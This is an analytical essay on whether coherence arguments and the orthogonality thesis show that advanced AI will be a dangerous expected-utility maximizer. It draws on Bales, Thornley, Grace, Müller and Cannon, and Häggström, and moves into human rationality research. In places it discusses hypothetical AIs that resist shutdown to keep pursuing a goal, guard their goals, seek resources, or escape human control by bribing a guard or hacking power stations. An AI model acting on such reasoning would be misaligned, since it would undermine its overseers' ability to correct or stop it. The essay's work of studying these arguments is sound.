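In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets out what must be true for the argument to apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least roughly as capable as a human.

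1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, there is a money pump that catches any agent who violates it.
2. Avoidance: AGI will not be open to money pumps.
3. Informativeness: knowing that AGI acts as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The first two premises, together with the theorem, imply that AGI will act like an expected-utility maximizer. The third makes that conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three premises.

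### The axioms that money pumps do not reach

No one has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Suppose the factory AI from earlier sections prefers a fast production line to a slow one, and prefers either to an explosion that kills the workers. It violates continuity if it would rather have the slow line for certain than accept any chance of an explosion, however small, to get the fast one.

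The closest anyone has come to a pump starts by giving the AI the fast line with a 10 percent risk of an explosion, then offering to remove the risk for a penny. The AI accepts, because it prefers the fast line minus a penny to the slow line, and the slow line to the gamble. It would also pay a penny to remove a risk of 1 percent, or of one in a billion. The price stays the same while the benefit shrinks toward nothing, which Bales calls quasi-exploitation. But the AI never suffers a guaranteed loss, because each penny removes a real risk of something it considers incomparably bad. If every line carried some risk of an explosion, the AI might never open the factory, which would be a different, practical problem.

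Defenders could claim that AGI will also avoid quasi-exploitation, but Bales is skeptical. An AI built to promote wellbeing might put an infinite negative value on infinite suffering, and would then pay some fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could try to exploit this kind of valuation by promising infinite benefits for £100, but giving money to a probable liar probably wouldn't be the AI's best way to pursue infinite benefits. Defenders could also drop continuity and use a weaker mathematical model, or keep it as a simplification. Either way, they would give up the claim that avoiding exploitation is enough to make an agent a maximizer.

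Completeness is more important, because many of the other arguments assume it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems of the kind that pessimists cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens, but they put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern self-defeating strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley also argues that Omohundro's original derivation overlooked completeness and continuity.

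An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option need not settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with $10 in each will choose the first if you add a dollar to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their own long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one.

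One money pump seems to work against such people. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus a dollar A−. The person has gaps between A and B and between B and A−, but prefers A to A−. They face two decisions in turn.

1. They may keep A or swap it for B.
2. If they took B, they may keep it or swap it for A−.

Their preferences allow each swap. If they make both, they end up with A− when they could have kept A, so they have lost a dollar for nothing.

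But their preferences don't require the swaps either. In the circular pump, the agent prefers each new item to the one it holds, so it can escape only by going against its preferences. Here the person can escape by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After turning down A, they refuse A− and keep the album. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they never preferred A− to B.

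Thornley argues that the rule works against every money pump for completeness, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. Under these conditions, the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent has given up A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both remaining options were worse than A and would not have given up A.

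Some critics replied that Thornley was attacking a careless way of talking, since any plain-English statement of a theorem leaves out some assumptions. One critic gave a short proof that an agent cannot have circular preferences if nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent without circular preferences can still have gaps in its preferences, and no utility function can represent preferences with gaps.

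Bales has a different reservation. He wants to model how AGI behaves, whether or not it decides by maximizing expected utility, and he suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds for this purpose, because he defines preferences by what an agent is disposed to choose, and an agent that must choose always chooses something. Thornley answers this kind of reasoning with the extra dollar. Adding a dollar to one of two options makes an indifferent agent prefer that option, but an agent with a preference gap may still have no preference.

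Thornley's rule is also demanding for a real agent, which has to remember what it has turned down. If the agent can't foresee its trades, it may find that everything still on offer is worse than what it gave up. Thornley would blame that loss on ignorance, which can also cause losses for an agent with complete preferences. The rule still shows that an AI could be very good at avoiding exploitation without becoming an expected-utility maximizer. It doesn't show that advanced AI will have preferential gaps, since training might remove them for some other reason.

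### Whether competence removes inconsistency

Avoidance is the premise that links capability to rationality. The case for it is that developers will put enormous effort into making AGI competent. They will keep and improve the systems that perform best and drop the others, and AI will help with the work. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should make AGI less exploitable.

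Bales thinks this argument has some force, but he doubts that the effort would remove exploitability altogether. He starts with company boards, which face fierce competition and often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director may be consistent, but the board's preferences go in a circle. Companies still use boards, presumably because the circles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales also mentions that greater intelligence might make consistency harder, since an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep in order.

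Inconsistent preferences harm an agent only if something exploits them. A swindler would have to know about the AI's circular preferences, want to exploit them, and control the things it cares about. If the preferences were among three grades of a rare mineral, only someone who could supply the mineral could profit. A swindler who couldn't use a money pump could still try the ways people usually exploit one another, which are force, lies, economic power and better information. A factory AI with consistent preferences could still pay a supplier far too much for steel because it had misjudged the market.

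Removing every inconsistency takes a lot of effort, which might be better spent on teaching the AI about the steel market. The calculations also become impossible if the AI describes the world in enough detail. It can use a rougher description, which loses detail, or approximate the calculations, which loses accuracy.

An inconsistent AI might also have a reason not to build a consistent successor. The factory AI from the first section prefers layout B to layout A, C to B, and A to C. To give its successor transitive preferences, it has to leave one of these out. If it leaves out the preference for A over C, the successor will prefer C to A and will pay to replace A with C. The original AI would regard that as paying to make the factory worse.

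Inconsistencies can still be unstable. An AI that wanted one thing on weekdays and another at weekends would have a reason, on weekdays, to disable its weekend preferences. But the result would depend on which preferences prevailed, and decision theory doesn't determine that.

Omohundro's critics raised a similar difficulty early on. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used his paper on AI drives as one of their five case studies. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. In the discussion below the case study, one participant mentions people who give up some mental sharpness for pleasure. Another replies that Omohundro's argument treats rationality only as a means, so giving some of it up for something one values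 more is no counterexample. The reply is correct, but it also explains why an agent might stop short of full consistency. If consistency is only a means, an agent should pursue it only as long as the benefit outweighs what the agent gives up.

Yudkowsky's claim is more careful than the premise Bales attacks. On Arbital, he grants that perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent has. He argues instead that humans won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in advance, because anything simple enough for us to spot would also be easy for the machine to fix. He lists several ways this could fail. A training process might produce great ability while overlooking some particular inconsistency, or an inconsistency might do too little damage to be worth correcting. Developers might also get a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms on a huge amount of computing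 power and preventing it from modifying itself. He gave a 75 percent probability that a dangerously capable agent will have gone through strong, general optimization. He also advises against relying on the assumption that advanced agents will be coherent when designing safety methods.

The argument still supports a narrower claim, that an AI will probably be consistent about the choices it is likely to face. An AI that trades with people all day, for example, will probably lose any habit that lets them take its money repeatedly. We have much less reason to expect it to be consistent about choices it never faces. Omohundro would answer that a self-improving system can look for inconsistencies there too, but Bales doubts that we should count on AI modifying itself in this way. There are also so many possible choices that the system would have to decide which ones were worth checking.

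### Almost any behavior fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that even if the first two premises were true, we would still know very little about what the machine would do, because we can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect expected-utility maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the reasoning: every behavior maximizes some utility function, but not every behavior is directed at a goal, so maximizing a utility function doesn't imply having a goal in the ordinary sense.

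An agent that seems to be caught in a money pump may also have consistent preferences. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Perhaps it most wants a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the more familiar case of somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They wanted a holiday, so the airline has not money-pumped them.

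An AI could have a utility function of this kind and be quite safe. Suppose the factory AI's utility is 1 when it does what the best manager in the industry would do or, if that would be illegal, when it shuts down the line and asks the owners. Otherwise its utility is 0. This AI maximizes expected utility and satisfies all four axioms, and it would be a fairly good employee.

If an AI knew exactly what each act would lead to, it would never need to weigh probabilities, and most of the theorem's axioms would be irrelevant. The theorem would imply little more than that an AI that chose A over B and B over C would also choose A over C, which is no reason to think it would kill everyone. But an AI with the goal of turning us all into paperclips would be at least as dangerous as one that faced uncertainty, so the danger must come mainly from its goals.

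Defenders of the argument reply that training scores an AI on its results, so it weeds out agents that go round in circles, including any that like doing so. This reply is reasonable, and it probably describes much of how AI companies train their systems today. But it adds the premise that the AI will care about results in the world rather than about its own actions or whole histories, and evidence for that premise has to come from how people train AI. If we knew that an AI cared about distant results and was competent at bringing them about, we would already know most of what worries the pessimist.

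Bales reaches much the same view. The third premise holds only if we can narrow down the utility functions and beliefs that an AGI might have, since strange enough beliefs can explain any behavior too. We might do this by studying today's training methods, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. For example, a coherent AI that gets one point for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, would have a use for almost unlimited computing power. But an AI could also be coherent and want only to win the present game using legal moves, in which case it would have no use for that much computing power.

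### Grace's weaker claim

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that any behavior might be coherent but thinks Shah's argument proves less than people suppose. His argument concerns what is logically possible, and in her view coherence arguments can still help forecast what is likely, because they can make some kinds of behavior more probable than others without ruling any out.

Grace also argues that coherence depends on what goes on inside an agent as well as on what it does. She gives the example of two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a twitching robot might be doing exactly what it wants,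 or its preferences might conflict. If they do, and it can notice and correct the conflict, its behavior will change.

Her example is an AI assistant that manages its owner's gym membership. It signs up for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a membership with no morning classes, when $5 would have bought at least as much. An observer could invent a utility function that made sense of these choices. But if the assistant only wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

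Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. The agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects a reformed agent to resemble its earlier self with fewer conflicts. If it used to trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It will also waste less, much as a company makes more progress when it stops replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses every policy. Grace therefore thinks that pressure toward coherence usually pushes agents to pursue their goals more effectively, and so pushes at least weakly toward danger.

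She doesn't claim that the pressure will succeed. Humans have been subject to it for hundreds of thousands of years and are still inconsistent, although computers have sometimes quickly done what took evolution a very long time. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions that an agent would have to meet before it reformed itself. It would have to be able to detect the inconsistency, face losses large enough to make fixing it a priority, be able to change its own preferences, and want to change them. It might not want to, since an agent that likes each of three trades might conclude that losing $3 was a good thing. According to the page, the pressure may be so weak as to be "often irrelevant".

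This is the best version of the pessimistic inference so far. It gives us reason to expect that, all else being equal, more capable systems will waste less and pursue fewer conflicting goals at once. But it applies only to systems that already have something like preferences, and we can't infer from it how large the effect will be. We have to measure whether the effect occurs in a particular kind of AI, and how large it is.

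### How much coherence a catastrophe requires

Pessimists may not need the claim that a superintelligence would maximize expected utility. Omohundro used expected utility to derive four "drives" that almost any goal would produce. An agent would try to use resources efficiently, avoid destruction, acquire more resources, and find new ways of reaching its goal. His example was a chess program that resists being switched off because it can't win games if it isn't running. But that reasoning doesn't depend on the four axioms. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that if an agent has minimal instrumental rationality, we can predict some of what it will seek as a means even if we know nothing about its final goals. The factory AI could have circular preferences among layouts, and a preferential gap between less noise and less dust, but all those plans would still need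 electricity.

The weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion, though. An AI may have some reason to acquire resources without that reason outweighing all its others. The pessimist's argument in the first section was that a coherent maximizer with a slightly wrong goal would take extreme measures to reach it. But an agent with several competing aims, or with a firm rule against breaking the law, might want a bigger budget and do no more than ask for one.

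Yudkowsky now argues mostly from training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares reason that developers reward AI for succeeding at difficult tasks, and that a system succeeds at them by working persistently around obstacles, which means acting as if it wanted something. Training gives developers little control over what the system ends up wanting. This argument doesn't depend on money pumps. But the certainty of the book's title is justified only if the machine pursues its odd wants so relentlessly that it leaves nothing for us, and a general pressure toward coherence doesn't guarantee that.

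Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, relies on a weaker assumption than expected utility maximization in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He objects to treating a broad argument about incentives as proof that AI will seek power. He worries instead that training produces many strange behaviors, that some of them will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. For that to happen, an AI would have to stick to one harmful project long enough to complete it. It could do that even if its preferences were so inconsistent that it would pay $3 for a series of trades that left it with what it started with.

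## Whether the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses

Two philosophers, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, think there is a logical mistake in the pessimists' standard argument that AI could cause human extinction, an existential risk. They take the argument to have two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

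In the singularity claim, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind people have. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, which is a greater degree of the human kind. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that the system never questions. Müller and Cannon mark the two senses with subscripts.

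1. $\text{Superintelligent}_g$ AI may well arrive, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of $\text{intelligence}_i$ can go with any goals.
3. So $\text{superintelligent}_{g,i}$ AI poses an existential risk.

Read this way, the argument uses one word in two senses, as does the textbook example in which feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and so no feather is dark. The fault remains even though general intelligence presumably includes the instrumental kind, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of the AI's mind, and the rest might still affect its goals.

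### One sense for both premises

If both premises are about general intelligence, the second implies that a mind able to think about anything, including its own goals, could have any goal. Müller and Cannon reply that people do revise their goals. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. To save the premise, a pessimist would have to hold that a superintelligence could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act on the new ones. People sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act on them, so the pessimist would need a substantial new argument to show that a greater intellect would not.

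Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human, has plenty of it within those games, but it threatens nobody because its calculations cover only the board. Omohundro's chess program, which resists being switched off, must also take into account its power supply and the people who control that supply. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, where a frame is whatever a system treats as relevant to its problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI that escaped human control would have to think like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can widen its frame that far would not also consider whether its goal is a good one.

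Müller and Cannon use the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved Go program. Pessimists expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to pay for a bribe, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to conclude that winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first set of thoughts but not the second.

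They do not conclude that AI is safe. They say that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very serious damage, and that they may have overlooked a better argument.

Their singularity claim may also be stronger than pessimists need. When Cannon presented the paper on the online forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape human control. Müller, who posts as VCM, accepted that the stronger claim might not be required. He also offered a more formal version of the argument. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is both out of control and able to have any goal, there is an existential risk. There is such a prospect, so there is such a risk. This version is valid because it refers to a single system throughout, but whether one system could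 have both traits remains in dispute.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can't think of any part of intelligence, including ethical reasoning, that would not serve some goal. As one of Cannon's readers remarked, a paperclip maximizer could write a philosophy essay if the essay would lead to more paperclips.

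He then considers the four ways of saving the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, since people can. It would also act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he uses "goals" to mean what an AI acts to achieve. How often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question and may depend on its design. His case therefore rests on the remaining possibility that it would reflect on its final goals but hardly ever revise them.

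Häggström's reason is much like Dung's. An agent needs a criterion for judging a new goal, and a paperclip maximizer's only criterion is paperclips, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI, which can read the maximizer's code, orders it to adopt the goal of ecosystem preservation. If the maximizer refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximizer obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer therefore adopts the new goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

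The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it makes the claim that an AI will keep its final goal true by definition. If every AI that changes its mind is said to have had a different goal all along, the claim can't help us predict how many real AIs will change their minds.

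Several of Cannon's readers similarly suggested that people revise only their intermediate goals, never their final ones. Bostrom discusses a harder case, in which somebody who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. A deeper final goal might explain this decision, such as wanting to become a person who cares about someone else. But Bostrom accepts that people sometimes willingly change their final goals, not just their beliefs about what those goals are.

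The argument about criteria also faces a more technical objection. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day without pressing it. The next day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. The critic replies that she made her mistake on the first day, when she still wanted the wall blue and chose not to press the button.

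Whether the critic is right depends on how Marian values the future. Another participant in the discussion distinguishes two kinds of agent. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $V_t$ the values the agent has at that time. An agent of the first kind judges the whole future by the values it has now, at time $t_0$, and maximizes

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]$$

An agent of the second kind judges each moment by the values it will have then, and maximizes

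$$E\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

The first kind of agent has a strong reason to protect its values, while the second would do best to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. Both choose effective means to what they care about, so we can't infer from an AI's instrumental rationality alone that its goals will be stable. The participant who drew the distinction expects people to build the first kind, because humans are roughly like that and current AIs seem to be a little like that too. This forecast is sensible, but it relies on evidence about particular minds, and Häggström's argument was supposed to work without such evidence.

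### Understanding ethics without accepting it

An AI trying to overpower people would probably need to understand some of their ethical reasoning. If it wanted a guard to let it out, it would benefit from knowing which guards would refuse a bribe on principle and which would break a rule to save a life. It might need less of this understanding if it could seize power stations by hacking and never had to negotiate with anyone. But it is reasonable to grant Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence would understand ethics well.

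As the solvent case showed, understanding ethics would not by itself commit the AI to it. Häggström adds that when Müller and Cannon call a thought "accessible" to an AI, they might mean that the AI can consider whether it is true, or that the AI can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any moral claim that people can, but it might not accept the claim, since greater intelligence makes some conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, harder to reach.

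Häggström then goes too far in supposing that for AlphaGo+++ "better" would mean "leading to more wins at Go", so that it would reject the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them. A machine that understood human language would know that people don't use "better" that way. He also gives the familiar and more convincing answer that the machine could agree that killing everyone would lower the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, and carry on anyway because it cares about Go.

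On the forum, Müller said that on his and Cannon's interpretation, the orthogonality thesis implies that an AI can't even consider such a claim. A reader replied that an AI can consider any claim without being moved by it. The reader is right, because the thesis is about which goals an agent can have and doesn't limit what it can think about. This also makes the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary seem less arbitrary. AlphaGo+++ has a reason to think about its power supply, because it will lose without power. It also has a reason to learn what people consider honorable, because this affects how they will treat it. Neither reason gives it a reason to want to be honorable, unless moral knowledge can motivate an agent by itself, as Häggström's "Tall Order" would require.

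Müller and Cannon consider adding a premise that the AI would have moral insight but no moral motivation. They object that this premise would need its own defense and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. Both points are fair, but a pessimist could accept them and still argue that there is a risk. That argument requires only that a very capable AI could have some harmful goal, and the human ability to reflect does little to rule that out. One of Cannon's readers imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent but never change sides, because their loyalties came from history and not from an argument. Another imagines an AI that is too busy to reflect. It destroys all life and proves every possible theorem about Go before it stops to think, 30 million years later, and realizes that Go doesn't matter.

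Müller and Cannon's question is still worth asking about real systems, because a machine that has learned to step back from every problem might also step back from its goals, even if those goals gave it no reason to. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If moral truth attracts every intelligent mind, all paths end in the same place. There could also be a moderate number of endpoints, in which case engineers would need to start the AI on a path toward a good one.

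### What Bostrom's definition settles

In the forum discussion, VCM admitted that he and Cannon had left "instrumental intelligence" somewhat under-defined. He added that people who use the concept to describe AI still have to explain what it would be in the machines we are building, and that rational choice theory alone is not enough for that.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, so a superintelligence in his sense is by definition extremely good at choosing means, and he doesn't have to show that intelligence brings this skill. A machine that proved theorems and wrote flawless code but made hopeless plans would not qualify. The definition suits his purpose, which was to predict what powerful systems would do. But high scores on capability tests are not enough to show that a system meets it. A pessimist who starts from those scores must also show that the system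 is good at choosing means.

1. AI systems are improving on tests of capability, and one will eventually outperform people on nearly all of them.
2. That system will be a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence is excellent at choosing means to its goals.

The second step is true if "superintelligence" means a system with outstanding performance, as in Bostrom's 2014 book. The third step is true by definition if the word means a system with outstanding instrumental reasoning, as in his 2012 paper. Müller and Cannon looked for a change of meaning between general and instrumental intelligence, but the change from performance to instrumental rationality matters more here.

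Evidence could close this gap. If the tests included running a company for ten years, a system that beat every human would almost certainly have to choose its means well. Passing thousands of short exams would be much weaker evidence, because each exam supplies the goal and usually makes clear what kind of answer is wanted.

Even a system that met Bostrom's definition might not be the pessimist's maximizer of expected utility. Bostrom says that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. He also sees no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs about probabilities, since an agent that never bets is at little risk from a Dutch book and avoids the effort of being consistent. Meeting the definition also wouldn't give a system good judgment or moral motivation.

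Having a skill is also different from using it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI used their capabilities toward a given goal. The tasks combined gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan, and the researchers used subtasks to work out each model's capabilities. Most of the models did not make full use of them. The factory AI would show the same weakness if it could measure machine speeds accurately and draw up an excellent schedule from accurate speeds, but measured each machine only once, and carelessly, when asked for the best schedule. The results show that a gap between capability and use can exist, and that researchers can measure it separately from capability. The models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little from the results about the size of the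 gap in today's systems.

Poor results can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may be pursuing its goal as well as it can but lack the ability to reach it. The researchers therefore tested their agent's capabilities first, then changed its surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals. They also examined its internal activity for representations of its surroundings and plans, to see whether its actions were consistent with them. Success at an easy task is just as ambiguous, because a capable agent can succeed without trying hard, as a grandmaster can against a beginner.

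## How far intelligence and rational thinking come apart in people

People, too, can have an ability and fail to use it. Keith Stanovich called the extreme case "dysrationalia" and proposed it as a new learning disability in *Dysrationalia* (1993). The dictionary site Word Spy quotes his definition as "the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence". He explains in Scientific American that he formed the word by analogy with "dyslexia".

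Stanovich was partly making a point about how specialists defined learning disabilities. They looked for a skill, such as reading, that lagged well behind a child's IQ. But any skill that IQ tests leave out can lag behind IQ, so the list of possible disabilities depends on what the test designers chose to include. Rational thinking was his example of such a skill. His argument shows that someone could be intelligent and irrational, but not how often this happens.

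In this research, "rational thinking" covers instrumental and epistemic rationality. Psychologists measure it mostly with puzzles from the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed in the 1970s that people rely on mental shortcuts (heuristics) that lead to predictable errors (biases). Most of the puzzles have a right answer, so psychologists can learn little from them about wisdom or moral conduct.

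### The algorithmic mind and the reflective mind

If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 pence. Many people say 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The arithmetic is easy, yet Stanovich and West point out that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got the answer wrong.

In *On the distinction between rationality and intelligence* (2012), Stanovich explains such mistakes with a three-part model of the mind. The **autonomous mind** is the set of fast, automatic processes that bring "10 pence" to mind. The **algorithmic mind** is a person's computing power, which they need to hold that answer back, keep the quantities in memory and do the sum. The **reflective mind** is their goals, beliefs and habits of thought, including how inclined they are to check an answer that came easily. IQ tests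 mostly measure the algorithmic mind, and an MIT student who says 10 pence has plenty of computing power but hasn't used it to check the answer.

IQ tests can miss the habit of accepting the first answer that comes to mind, because test-takers know they should think hard. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* that tests of abstract reasoning also don't usually suggest a tempting wrong answer. Someone with this habit may lose few points on pattern puzzles and still fail the bat-and-ball problem.

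Other errors come from missing knowledge. Suppose a virus infects 1 person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also comes back positive for 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one with the virus tests positive, and so do about 50 healthy people, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 1 in 51, or 2 percent, chance of having the virus. When people are asked for this chance, their most common answer is 95 percent. People who have never learned to take account of a base rate (how common something is to begin with) may get this wrong however carefully they reflect. Stanovich and West count such knowledge as part of rationality too.

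The model is hard to test because a correct answer doesn't prove that someone stopped to reflect. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Thompson and colleagues in which more intelligent people were more likely to give the right answer quickly, by intuition, possibly because they had practiced this kind of reasoning until it became automatic.

### Biases that track intelligence and biases that hardly do

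In 2000, Stanovich and West reviewed their early experiments. They had given university students a range of reasoning problems and compared the results with scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test that correlates strongly with IQ. A correlation of 1 would mean that SAT scores predicted reasoning scores exactly, and 0 would mean that SAT scores were no help in predicting them.

The correlations were positive but modest. Among about 530 students, SAT scores correlated at 0.41 with the ability to judge whether an argument was logical when its conclusion clashed with common knowledge. They correlated at 0.38 with statistical reasoning, such as weighing a large survey of car owners against one friend's story. Students with higher scores were also slightly less prone to outcome bias (a correlation of 0.17), which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision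 maker knew. Overconfidence was almost unrelated to ability.

In seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found no correlation between cognitive ability and a long list of classic biases. One was the sunk-cost effect, as when someone sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive. Another was the certainty effect, which can lead people to violate the axioms of expected utility, as in the choices between $1 million and $5 million described earlier.

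In a further experiment, ability did help people avoid some errors. One was denominator neglect, such as preferring a bowl with 9 winning beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10 because nine winners sounds like more. Another was probability matching. If 70 percent of the cards in a pack are red and a player has to guess the color of each card, always guessing red is right 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess red about 70 percent of the time, which is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

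Myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favor of one's own side, is the thinking error most clearly separate from intelligence. Stanovich and West told one group of students that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78 percent thought the United States should ban it. A second group read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was just as dangerous, and only 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. The statistics given to both groups were real figures for the Explorer. Students above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it.

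The same was true of beliefs people already had. Smokers were less likely than others to accept that secondhand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer. Stanovich and West compared more and less able students on 15 such issues and found no issue on which the more able group was less biased.

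Intelligence helps much more when people are warned to set their opinions aside. In one logic task, researchers told students to assume that the premises were true, however odd they seemed. For example, if all things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked, then cigarettes are good for the health. More intelligent students are better at accepting that this conclusion follows. In the car experiment, nobody warned the students that their nationality might affect their judgment.

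The design of an experiment can also determine whether a bias correlates with intelligence. In the conjunction fallacy, people read about a woman who sounds like a feminist activist and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stanovich and West found that the bias was unrelated to cognitive ability when separate groups each judged one statement. When Burgoyne and colleagues showed both statements to the same person, avoiding the fallacy correlated at 0.39 with a test of abstract reasoning. A clever person can notice the contradiction when both statements are visible. Kahneman has argued that much of life is like the experiment with separate groups, since we usually meet only one version of a problem.

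### How student samples and short tests lower correlations

Most of these results come from university students, who have already passed through a selection for ability. Height helps in basketball, but among professional players it may seem to matter little because they are nearly all tall. Psychologists call this restriction of range. If *r* is the correlation in the whole population, and *u* is the spread of ability in the sample (its standard deviation) divided by the spread in the population, the correlation in a sample selected for ability will be about

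$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

A sample of everyone with above-average intelligence has a *u* of about 0.60. A correlation of 0.6 in the population would then fall to 0.41 in the sample.

A commenter on the forum post *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* objected that Stanovich and West's correlations would be much higher in the general population, because the students they tested, by the commenter's reading, came from the upper half of SAT takers. Stanovich and West had made the same point about their own figures in 2000, though they didn't think it explained the whole gap.

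Short tests cause a separate problem. Someone may get the bat-and-ball problem right because they saw it on television last week, or wrong because they misread it. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects stable differences between people instead of luck. The correlation that researchers observe is the true one multiplied by a factor that depends on the reliability of both tests:

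$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

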